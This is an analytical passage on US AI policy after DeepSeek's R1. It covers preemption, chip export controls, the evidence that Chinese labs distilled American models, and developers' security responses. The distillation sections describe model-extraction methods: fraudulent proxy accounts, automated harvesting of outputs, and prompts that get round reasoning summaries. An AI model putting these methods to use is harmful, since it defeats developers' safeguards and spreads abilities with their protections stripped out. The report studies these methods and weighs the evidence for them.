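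Another critique, the Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), objected to the letter's treatment of China. It described the letter as protectionism in "democratic garb" and its warnings as a tiresome repeat of those about Huawei and TikTok. OpenAI would gain if its customers could not use a free competitor, but that interest does not rule out a real security risk, and tests that CAISI published in September confirmed part of OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's safeguards.

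One argument for federal preemption of state AI laws does not depend on R1. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told a House hearing in September 2025 that threats to national security and economic stability make frontier AI a federal matter. He drew on the concern in the Federalist Papers, the 1780s essays defending the US Constitution, about states interfering with one another's trade. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee argued both that no single state should set rules for the whole country and that the United States risked "ceding its dominance" to China. The constitutional argument is stronger because it would hold even if the American lead were growing, but it doesn't settle how strict the federal rules should be.

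### What the AI Action Plan adopted

The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, and each company could find something in it that it had asked for. The plan recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules. This was much weaker than preemption, and the plan added that the federal government should not stop states from passing "prudent laws". Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress, so no White House plan could have delivered it.

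Meta benefited because the plan made encouraging open-weight models a priority. VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority* links this to R1 and to the influence China gains when people build on its models. R1 probably made the case for open-weight models more persuasive, but Biden's chip rule had also left them unrestricted, so the plan continued an existing policy with stronger support.

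Anthropic welcomed the plan on the day it was released, praising its support for CAISI's testing, for laboratory security, and for research into how models work and how to control them. Many of these recommendations matched Anthropic's March submission. But the company said it would also have liked a duty to publish safety tests, which the plan did not include, and it was worried by the administration's recent decision on the H20 chip. Two months later, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the kind of work Anthropic had asked for.

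Support for open models continued in 2026. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that American leadership in AI would depend on a strong open ecosystem, not on a single frontier model.

### The fight over state laws

The first serious attempt at preemption failed before the plan came out. In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. Anthropic opposed it as "too blunt an instrument", and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium went further than OpenAI's request in March because it offered no federal testing programme in place of the state laws.

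On 8 September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, a bill on the safety of powerful models that drew on the lessons of SB 1047. The company said it would still prefer a federal law, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The bill, which the governor signed later that month, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which is close to what Anthropic had proposed in October 2024.

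Anthropic's position on state laws was therefore nearly the same before and after R1, and the March letter looks like a change of tactics for a new audience. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that regulators often lack the information to make good rules, but that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it may be too late to manage them easily. On that view, requiring developers to disclose test results is a reasonable first step because it gives regulators the missing information. By July 2026 he was asking for compulsory testing as well.

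The push for preemption continued in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* later went beyond voluntary testing and suggested that federal policymakers consider a dedicated regulatory organisation for frontier AI. It opposed new federal regimes for less capable models.

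### Chips from the H20 to remote access

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic's letter, the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 chip to China, as the company had wanted. In July it reversed course and said it would grant the licences. Anthropic objected that no Chinese chip could match the H20's memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read stored data, and it limits how fast a model can generate text. Huawei had chips with more raw computing power than the H20 but was struggling to make enough of them. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Anthropic replied that China would pursue self-reliance anyway.

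The United States loosened its export controls further in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, had until then presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of licence applications for Nvidia's H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20, and for less advanced chips. Exporters had to show there was enough supply for American customers, have the chips tested in the United States, and guard against misuse through remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A year after R1, the United States had become more willing to allow chip sales to China, the opposite of what Amodei had said DeepSeek's success required.

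In May 2026 the government tightened the controls on Chinese companies' operations abroad, when BIS issued guidance that these companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement dated from 2023, but there had been doubt about whether it still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get such chips through operations in countries like Malaysia.

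A Chinese company that could not buy chips could still pay a data centre in another country to run its work on them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that restricts this, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

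The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same rating. A Chinese company could therefore rent a cluster a little over a third that size before the rule applied. It could not avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, because the rule counts them together.

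None of the four developers had made this exact request in March 2025, though it fits Anthropic's general aim of closing gaps in the controls. The same rule formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Of the four developers' positions on the Diffusion Rule, Google's was closest to this outcome. Anthropic had wanted to restrict exports of some weights, and OpenAI had wanted to keep the three tiers.

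R1's influence on the November rule is hard to establish. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions, and did not mention DeepSeek. Morrison Foerster places it in a series of controls that began in October 2022, more than two years before R1. Both the January and November rules give licensing officials considerable discretion, so how strict the rules are in practice will depend on how many applications BIS approves.

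## What is the evidence that DeepSeek trained on American models?

By 2026 there was strong evidence that DeepSeek was collecting the outputs of American models to train its own. The evidence that it built the original R1 this way is much weaker. The accusers often treat the two claims as one, but only the claim about R1 affects what could be concluded from its release in January 2025. If DeepSeek copied R1's abilities from o1, the release was weaker evidence about how fast a Chinese company could advance by itself and whether chip controls were working.

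The table grades each accusation by how specific the evidence is, whether its dates fit, and how much of it outsiders can check.

| Date | Accuser | Basis | Evidence on the original R1 | Evidence on later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Heavy traffic through developer accounts in late 2024 | Weak to moderate | None |
| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | Internal review of accounts linked to DeepSeek's employees | Little added | Moderate |
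| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | Account data traced to DeepSeek's researchers | None, as it gave no dates | Fairly strong |
| 23 April 2026 | White House | Unpublished government information | None | Weak, as it concerned China in general |
| 8 September 2026 | Three US agencies | Unpublished, with a list of 12 American models | Weak | Moderate |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Account data and details of how DeepSeek used the outputs | None | Strong |
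| 30 October 2026 | Press reports | Mostly anonymous sources | None | Weak |

### The first claims, in January 2025

The accusations began on Tuesday 28 January 2025, the day after the market fell, when David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, according to the South China Morning Post. OpenAI was more cautious, saying it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", Bass and Ghaffary (2025) reported in *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*.

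The most specific evidence came from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Its security researchers saw large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. Data Center Dynamics, which repeated this report from Bloomberg, added that OpenAI had provided no proof of its own claims.

The timing is consistent with DeepSeek having trained on OpenAI's models, since it released V3 in December and R1 in January. If Microsoft was right about the accounts, DeepSeek was using OpenAI's models heavily while it built R1. But traffic records show who sent queries and how many, and they give little evidence of how the answers were used. Developers also query rivals' models to compare them with their own. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published the records, so outsiders could not even check whether the accounts were linked to DeepSeek.

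Another early clue was that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. Yusuf Mahmood treats this as a sign of large-scale copying in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to the House committee on competition with China. Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Trump's agenda. V3's misidentification is weak evidence of copying, because the web is full of text written by ChatGPT and any model trained on web pages can learn to call itself ChatGPT.

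The same House committee concluded in April 2025 that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood writes that independent reporting corroborated this, but the two news stories he cites, both from 29 January 2025, rely on the original accusers. One is about OpenAI's investigation and the other is about Sacks's remark.

### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

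*DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. It says that the researchers did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of that training, and that all the data in that phase came from the web.

DeepSeek therefore accepts that R1 learned something from OpenAI's outputs but denies adding them to the training data on purpose. The denial covers only OpenAI's outputs, and only in the last phase of the base model's training and the reasoning examples. It does not cover outputs from Anthropic's or Google's models, or the roughly 200,000 examples of writing, translation and factual answers in R1's fine-tuning set, which came partly from data DeepSeek had prepared for V3.

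Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested it had not needed them. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Although DeepSeek disclosed its method, it did not publish its training data, so the referees could judge whether the method worked but not where all the data came from.

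### How much of R1 could copying explain?

R1-Zero is the best evidence for DeepSeek's account, because it came close to R1's level in mathematics without any worked examples to imitate. Copied examples in the later stages of training could explain R1's readable style, but hardly its mathematical ability. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, which made its reasoning hard to copy directly.

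DeepSeek's researchers write that the training data for V3, R1-Zero's base model, included a large amount of worked reasoning, which let V3 produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. If some of that reasoning came from OpenAI's models, R1-Zero benefited from it too. But other developers' base models learned from the same web, so this would not be unique to DeepSeek.

*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, suggests that DeepSeek may have relied on Western models in place of its own hardware, which would contradict its low reported costs. This confuses base-model training with later training. Most of the chip time went into training V3's base model, and the reported total is close to what standard formulas predict for a model of that size. Distillation could have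 saved research and later training, but it would not have reduced the computation needed to train the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Mahmood suggests a smaller role for copying. Citing DeepSeek's own paper, he guesses that DeepSeek used a few accounts to produce a few thousand samples for R1. But according to the paper, people and a language model produced the few thousand starting examples by rewriting R1-Zero's own solutions. An OpenAI model could have done some of the rewriting, but nothing in the paper's description shows that one did.

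DeepSeek knew how well distillation works, since its own experiments had shown that a small model learned more from R1's outputs than from direct reinforcement learning. That gave the company a motive to distil stronger models, and Microsoft's observation suggests it had the opportunity. DeepSeek may have deliberately copied parts of R1 from other models, but nobody has shown publicly that it did or that R1's reasoning depended on copying.

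### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in February 2026

OpenAI's memo of 12 February 2026 to the House China committee was mainly about what DeepSeek had done since R1. OpenAI accused the company of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

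The accusation was more specific than the one in January 2025, because it was about employees and described a pattern of behaviour. OpenAI also reported similar activity by several other Chinese developers, by some university laboratories, and in Russia. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", which went further than the new evidence about R1 supported.

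Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the use broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

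Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Their users asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning, for grades that could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and for politically acceptable answers to questions that China censors.

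The tasks resemble steps in training a model, which makes them better evidence than a count of requests would be. Anthropic called its confidence in the attribution "high", but outsiders cannot examine the account data, and Anthropic did not publish a sample that would let them test the claim.

### What 150,000 exchanges could do

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were 0.9% of the total of about 16.55 million across the three counts, but the number is large relative to R1's main fine-tuning set, which had about 800,000 examples. If each exchange supplied one example, they would make up 19% of that set, or 25% of its 600,000 reasoning examples.

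The comparison is largely inconclusive, mainly because Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges, which could all have taken place after January 2025. Anthropic wrote that all three campaigns targeted coding, tool use, and reasoning in agents. R1 could not use tools such as search engines, so that description fits DeepSeek's later models better.

An exchange also doesn't always produce a training example, because developers discard many answers and some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade text instead of writing it. R1's reinforcement learning used 512 answers at each step. If Claude had graded one answer per exchange, 150,000 exchanges would have covered only 293 steps, while the last round of R1's training alone had 1,700.

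But a developer can use a small number of grades to train its own grader. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of answers, which it says V3 had judged. Claude could have judged more than twice that many pairs in 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek could therefore have gained much from Claude despite the 1% share. The number of exchanges equals 19% of the number of R1's examples, but Claude may not have supplied any of those examples.

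Anthropic argued from its findings that people had wrongly taken Chinese developers' rapid progress as proof that export controls did not work, when that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It added that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. In January 2025, Amodei had taken no position on the distillation reports and had accepted DeepSeek's account of R1's training for the sake of argument.

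The first half of Anthropic's argument weakens R1 as evidence against the controls only if R1 depended on distillation, which the post does not show. The second half is true of training a large base model but less true of distillation itself. DeepSeek said that creating R1's fine-tuning data cost $10,000, and a company with a good base model can train it on 800,000 examples for far less than the cost of training a new model. Distillation makes chip controls easier to get around at the fine-tuning stage, as Anthropic acknowledged when it wrote that such attacks "undermine" them.

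### The White House memo of April 2026

The US government made the same accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. That is similar to Anthropic's figure of about 24,000 accounts, so the White House may have relied partly on the companies' findings.

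Kratsios promised to share intelligence with developers and help them build defences. A Lawfare commentary called the memo "governmental fist-shaking" and expressed doubt that it would worry Chinese laboratories. TechRadar reported that the State Department then sent a cable to warn other countries, this time naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The day before the memo, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, gave senators a more careful assessment. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that it was unclear how much this helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up, because it cannot copy a whole model and a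 developer that uses it still needs chips, algorithms and skilled researchers.

Mahmood had argued the opposite six days earlier. He told the House committee that Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones so regularly that copying is a more natural explanation than independent work. But a company that reads its rivals' papers and reproduces their methods will also trail them by a few months. The lag has not been very regular either, since estimates for R1 and its successors range from about three months to nearly ten.

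### The joint advisory of September 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) made the most direct official claim about R1 on 8 September 2026, in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek had distilled American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. They also named Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

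The list of models that follows this claim does not fit the original R1. The agencies name 12 models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Eight of them came out after 20 January 2025:

- **Anthropic:** Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5
- **Google:** previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5
- **xAI:** Grok 4

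DeepSeek could not have used any of these to train a model it had already released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released on 29 September 2025, too late to fit even the agencies' own dates. The other four entries are GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", and the last two do not exactly match the names of any OpenAI models. The list leaves out o1, the model DeepSeek would have had most reason to copy for R1.

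The agencies may have meant "R1" and "V3" to include later versions, such as the R1 update of May 2025 and V3.1, released that summer. FDD reports that some developers accused DeepSeek of copying Google's Gemini for the R1 update, but it does not describe their evidence. If the agencies did mean to include later versions, the list plausibly describes what DeepSeek did during 2025, but it gives little support to their statement about the R1 of "early 2025".

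They also called DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out data acquired through distillation. The figure does exclude the cost of data, but buying the data would not have cost much. For example, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each from o1, at OpenAI's price of $60 per million tokens, would have cost $240,000, about 4% of the published figure. Copying would have saved DeepSeek the much larger cost of the research behind the answers, which the $5.6 million also leaves out.

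The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the sophistication and scale of the campaigns, which amount to billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text used to train V3's base model, though distilled text can have far more influence than its volume suggests because developers use it in the last stages of training. The scale of the campaigns is evidence of how hard the companies tried, but it doesn't by itself establish how much they gained.

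The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them. The agencies did not publish the evidence for their claim. Anthropic had been sharing its findings with the authorities since at least February, so the agencies may have relied partly on developers' records, and their conclusion may not be fully independent of the companies'.

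### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in the summer of 2026

Anthropic published its most detailed evidence the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which gave new figures for five Chinese companies. Earlier in the year, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
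|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek was no longer a minor case by July, when its total for two weeks was about 80 times the number Anthropic had attributed to it in February. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's daily averages are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic may have chosen DeepSeek's busiest two weeks and a whole season for Alibaba.

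According to Anthropic, DeepSeek secretly passed some requests to Claude from customers who were using certain programming tools, returned Claude's answers as if they were its own model's, and kept the exchanges for training. Some of the 12.1 million exchanges may therefore have served customers and never become training data. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had found a way to recover reasoning that Claude was meant to show only as a summary.

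Anthropic accused Moonshot of the same practice and counted almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot had passed on in one ten-day period. Anthropic also said that traffic coming through DeepSeek included login details for a Russian government database.

These claims are specific enough for outsiders to check some of them. A customer who had saved DeepSeek's answers from July could compare them with Claude's, and an organisation whose data Anthropic described might recognise it. This makes the September evidence stronger than a general accusation of copying, though the account records remain with Anthropic. Anthropic also had little to gain from admitting that a Chinese rival had reached its models 12 million times in two weeks despite its defences.

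Some of the accusations against Moonshot involve the newest American models. Kratsios accused the company that summer of distilling Anthropic's Fable. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates his accusation to June, while Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* dates it to July. The three agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot mainly using Opus, an older line of models, and mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable.

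On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A month later, reports emerged that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had used outputs from OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the claim rested largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence confirmed it. The claim is consistent with DeepSeek's earlier conduct but adds little proof.

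### Replies from China and from critics

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April 2026 accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. DeepSeek's only detailed denial is therefore still the one it gave *Nature*, which concerns R1 and not the events of 2026.

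American critics focused on how the accusers had trained their own models. In January 2025, 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* mocked OpenAI for objecting to someone training on its data without permission or payment, when it had built its own models that way. CyberScoop made a similar point about the advisory, noting that authors, artists and media organisations were suing American developers over their training data. OpenAI's position became harder to defend in March 2025, when it asked the government to protect its right to train on copyrighted work.

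DeepSeek's accounts allegedly broke terms that users accept when they sign up, and some of the later accounts used false identities, whereas much of the text OpenAI trained on was open to anyone on the web. This difference supports OpenAI's complaint about fraud and breach of contract, but not a complaint about fairness, since many authors never agreed to the use of their work either. The criticism concerns whether the accusers deserve sympathy, not whether DeepSeek did what they describe.

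The timing of the accusations also suited the accusers. OpenAI first accused DeepSeek when investors were asking why OpenAI's models cost so much more than DeepSeek's. It sent its memo to Congress a month after the US government had eased the rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a new model. As the Taipei Times noted, free Chinese models threaten companies that charge for access. Anthropic used its February post to defend export controls it had long supported, and published it one day before withdrawing its promise to pause development. It cited competition as a reason for withdrawing the promise, but did not connect the two announcements.

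These interests are a good reason to doubt the accusers' estimates of how much distillation helped DeepSeek, since the estimates affect policy and nobody has publicly measured how much it helped. They are a weaker reason to doubt that distillation took place, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported such activity on their own systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to admit that their defences had not stopped it.

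### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

The safety argument against distillation developed mainly in 2026. In January 2025, OpenAI complained to Bloomberg about groups in China trying to "replicate advanced U.S. AI models". In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned the government that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards, but neither attributed this to copying.

OpenAI said in its memo of February 2026 that safeguards often disappear when a developer copies capabilities through distillation, which makes misuse easier in areas such as biology and chemistry. Anthropic made the same argument 11 days later, warning that dangerous abilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely" and that the risk would grow if developers released the copied models openly.

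A model trained on another's outputs imitates whatever those outputs contain, so it could plausibly learn the other model's skills without its caution. A developer that wants to copy Claude's programming ability, for example, will collect useful answers about programming and few refusals. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in its own research, distillation from a frontier model could help produce dangerous biological or computer-security abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gave no figures, so others cannot yet judge the size of the effect.

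DeepSeek's own safety tests show that distillation need not weaken a model's safeguards. The three agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling GPT-4o for both R1 and V3. In those tests, V3 was about as safe as GPT-4o, and only R1 was far easier to jailbreak. If distillation had removed R1's safeguards, V3 should have been easy to jailbreak too, so R1's later training is the more likely cause.

A developer can add safeguards after distillation, as DeepSeek tried to do in R1's last round of training, or neglect them in a model built without distillation. Distillation adds to the danger mainly because it may give a less careful developer a dangerous ability sooner. That is a serious concern if open-weight models are only months behind, but how serious depends on how much distillation shortens the lag, which Toner considered unclear.

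Kratsios also warned in April 2026 that distillation could remove protections meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek had asked Claude for answers that would pass Chinese censorship fits this concern. But the concern is about political bias, and has little to do with whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

### From broken terms to national security

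The legal complaint changed less than the language used to describe it. Toner told the Senate that the American companies regarded distillation by competitors as a breach of their terms of service, and therefore of contract. She thought it might also count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, if it let a developer recreate a rival's training data. Even that would differ from stealing a model's weights, which would give the thief the whole model at once.

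By late 2026, US officials were treating distillation as a threat to national security. The NSA, CISA and FBI described it in a cybersecurity advisory, which they also use to warn about hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies whose covert distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft", KEYT reported. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* also argued for penalties.

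R1 started this change by making distillation a public issue and giving the later accusations their best-known example. But most of the evidence behind the government's position concerns what DeepSeek and other Chinese companies did after R1. In February 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to sue DeepSeek. A lawsuit would have required OpenAI to show its evidence in court, where DeepSeek could have contested it. The government can impose sanctions without publishing the account records behind them.

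## Did developers tighten their security?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their security in the year after R1's release. People inside OpenAI said DeepSeek had sped this up there, and such direct testimony is rare for the changes that followed the release. R1 also prompted OpenAI to become more open in one way, by showing users more of its models' reasoning. Outsiders have verified few of the new security measures, and the developers say Chinese companies kept copying their models' outputs.

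### Weights, secrets and outputs

AI companies use the word "security" for three kinds of work. They protect model weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. They protect secrets such as training methods and plans for unreleased products. They also try to stop customers from using a model's answers to train a rival model.

Guarding weights and secrets does nothing against distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Copiers usually have access to nothing else, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the leading developers founded. R1's weights take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and someone stealing a closed model of that size would have to get all of it out of a guarded network. A fine-tuning set as large as R1's needs only 800,000 answers, or about 16 gigabytes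 of text at 5,000 tokens each, and the developer itself sends such answers to paying customers.

| Date | Measure | What it mainly protects | Link to R1 | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI shows more of o3-mini's reasoning | Nothing; it gives users more information | Altman credited R1 | Any user could see it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI checks developers' identities | Both the public and trade secrets | Made by the press, not OpenAI | The rules are public, their effect is not |
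| May 2025 | Anthropic raises its security level | The public, and trade secrets too | None stated | Partial, through audits |
| May 2025 | Google and Anthropic summarise reasoning | Mostly trade secrets | None stated | Any user could see it |
| By July 2025 | OpenAI tightens internal security | Mostly trade secrets | Insiders said R1 sped it up | None |
| September 2025 | Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned firms | Both | Anthropic cited distillation, not DeepSeek | None |
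| 2026 | Developers detect copying and share warnings | Both | Anthropic named DeepSeek | None |

### OpenAI shows more of its reasoning

When OpenAI introduced o1-preview in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says this was partly for safety, because the company wanted to read the raw reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. That works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to look acceptable, and it did not want to show customers the unpolished result. It also cited "competitive advantage", which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on the reasoning.

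R1 showed its whole chain of thought, and users liked it. In the Reddit session of 31 January 2025, someone asked whether OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised "a much more helpful and detailed version" soon and added "credit to r1 for updating us", according to headset maker VIVE's blog. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said in the same session that showing all the reasoning would make the model easier to copy.

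OpenAI changed o3-mini about a week later. The company said in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* that the model now reviewed its raw reasoning, removed unsafe content, simplified complicated ideas and translated the result for users who did not speak English. Some users complained that this was still a summary. But the change had a practical benefit for developers, because the earlier overviews had made it hard to see why a prompt had failed and how to fix it, as TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains.

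OpenAI's decision to show users more of its model's reasoning is the clearest case of R1 changing what a frontier developer did. OpenAI made the change within three weeks of R1's release, and its chief executive had already named R1 as the reason. The change slightly weakened OpenAI's protection against copying while the company was accusing DeepSeek of copying it. OpenAI limited the risk by rewriting the reasoning before users saw it.

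### Other developers move to summaries

Google and Anthropic, by contrast, began showing users less of their models' reasoning. In early 2025 users could read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as they could with R1, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, a newsletter article on o3-mini. Anthropic also showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February. By the end of May, Google had replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 models with summaries, and Anthropic was summarising the longer chains of thought of its Claude 4 models. Customers who needed the full text could ask Anthropic's sales staff for it.

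The three companies ended up with nearly the same practice, with OpenAI showing more reasoning than before and the other two showing less. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that developers "typically obscure" the full reasoning. The timing of the two companies' cutbacks fits a defence against distillation, since DeepSeek had just shown how much a small model learns from a large one's written reasoning. But neither of the two tied its change to DeepSeek, and summaries are also easier for ordinary users to read.

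Summaries make copying harder but don't prevent it. The Forum says a copier can get around them by asking the model to write out its reasoning as part of the answer, giving it a flawed chain of thought to correct, or asking it to grade an answer and explain the grade. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026, users asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an existing answer and write it out step by step. This text may differ from the reasoning Claude would have used, but a developer can still train on it.

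### OpenAI's identity checks

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some developers to verify their identity before using its most advanced models. Someone from the organisation had to submit a government ID, which could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI did not promise that every organisation would be eligible, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*.

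The checks make it more expensive to run fake accounts in bulk. Anthropic later found one network controlling more than 20,000 accounts at once. If each account had needed its own verified organisation, the network would have had to borrow about 5,000 people's documents and use each person's four times over a year. But the checks do much less to stop a real company that verifies itself once and resells its access.

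Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* says the ID checks target both unsafe use and theft of intellectual property, and notes that they followed the investigation into a group linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI's announcement, which a developer quoted in the company forum post *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, presented verification simply as a way to "unlock access" to better models. The checks are a substantive change that came after R1. Defending against DeepSeek is a plausible motive for them, but OpenAI did not state it.

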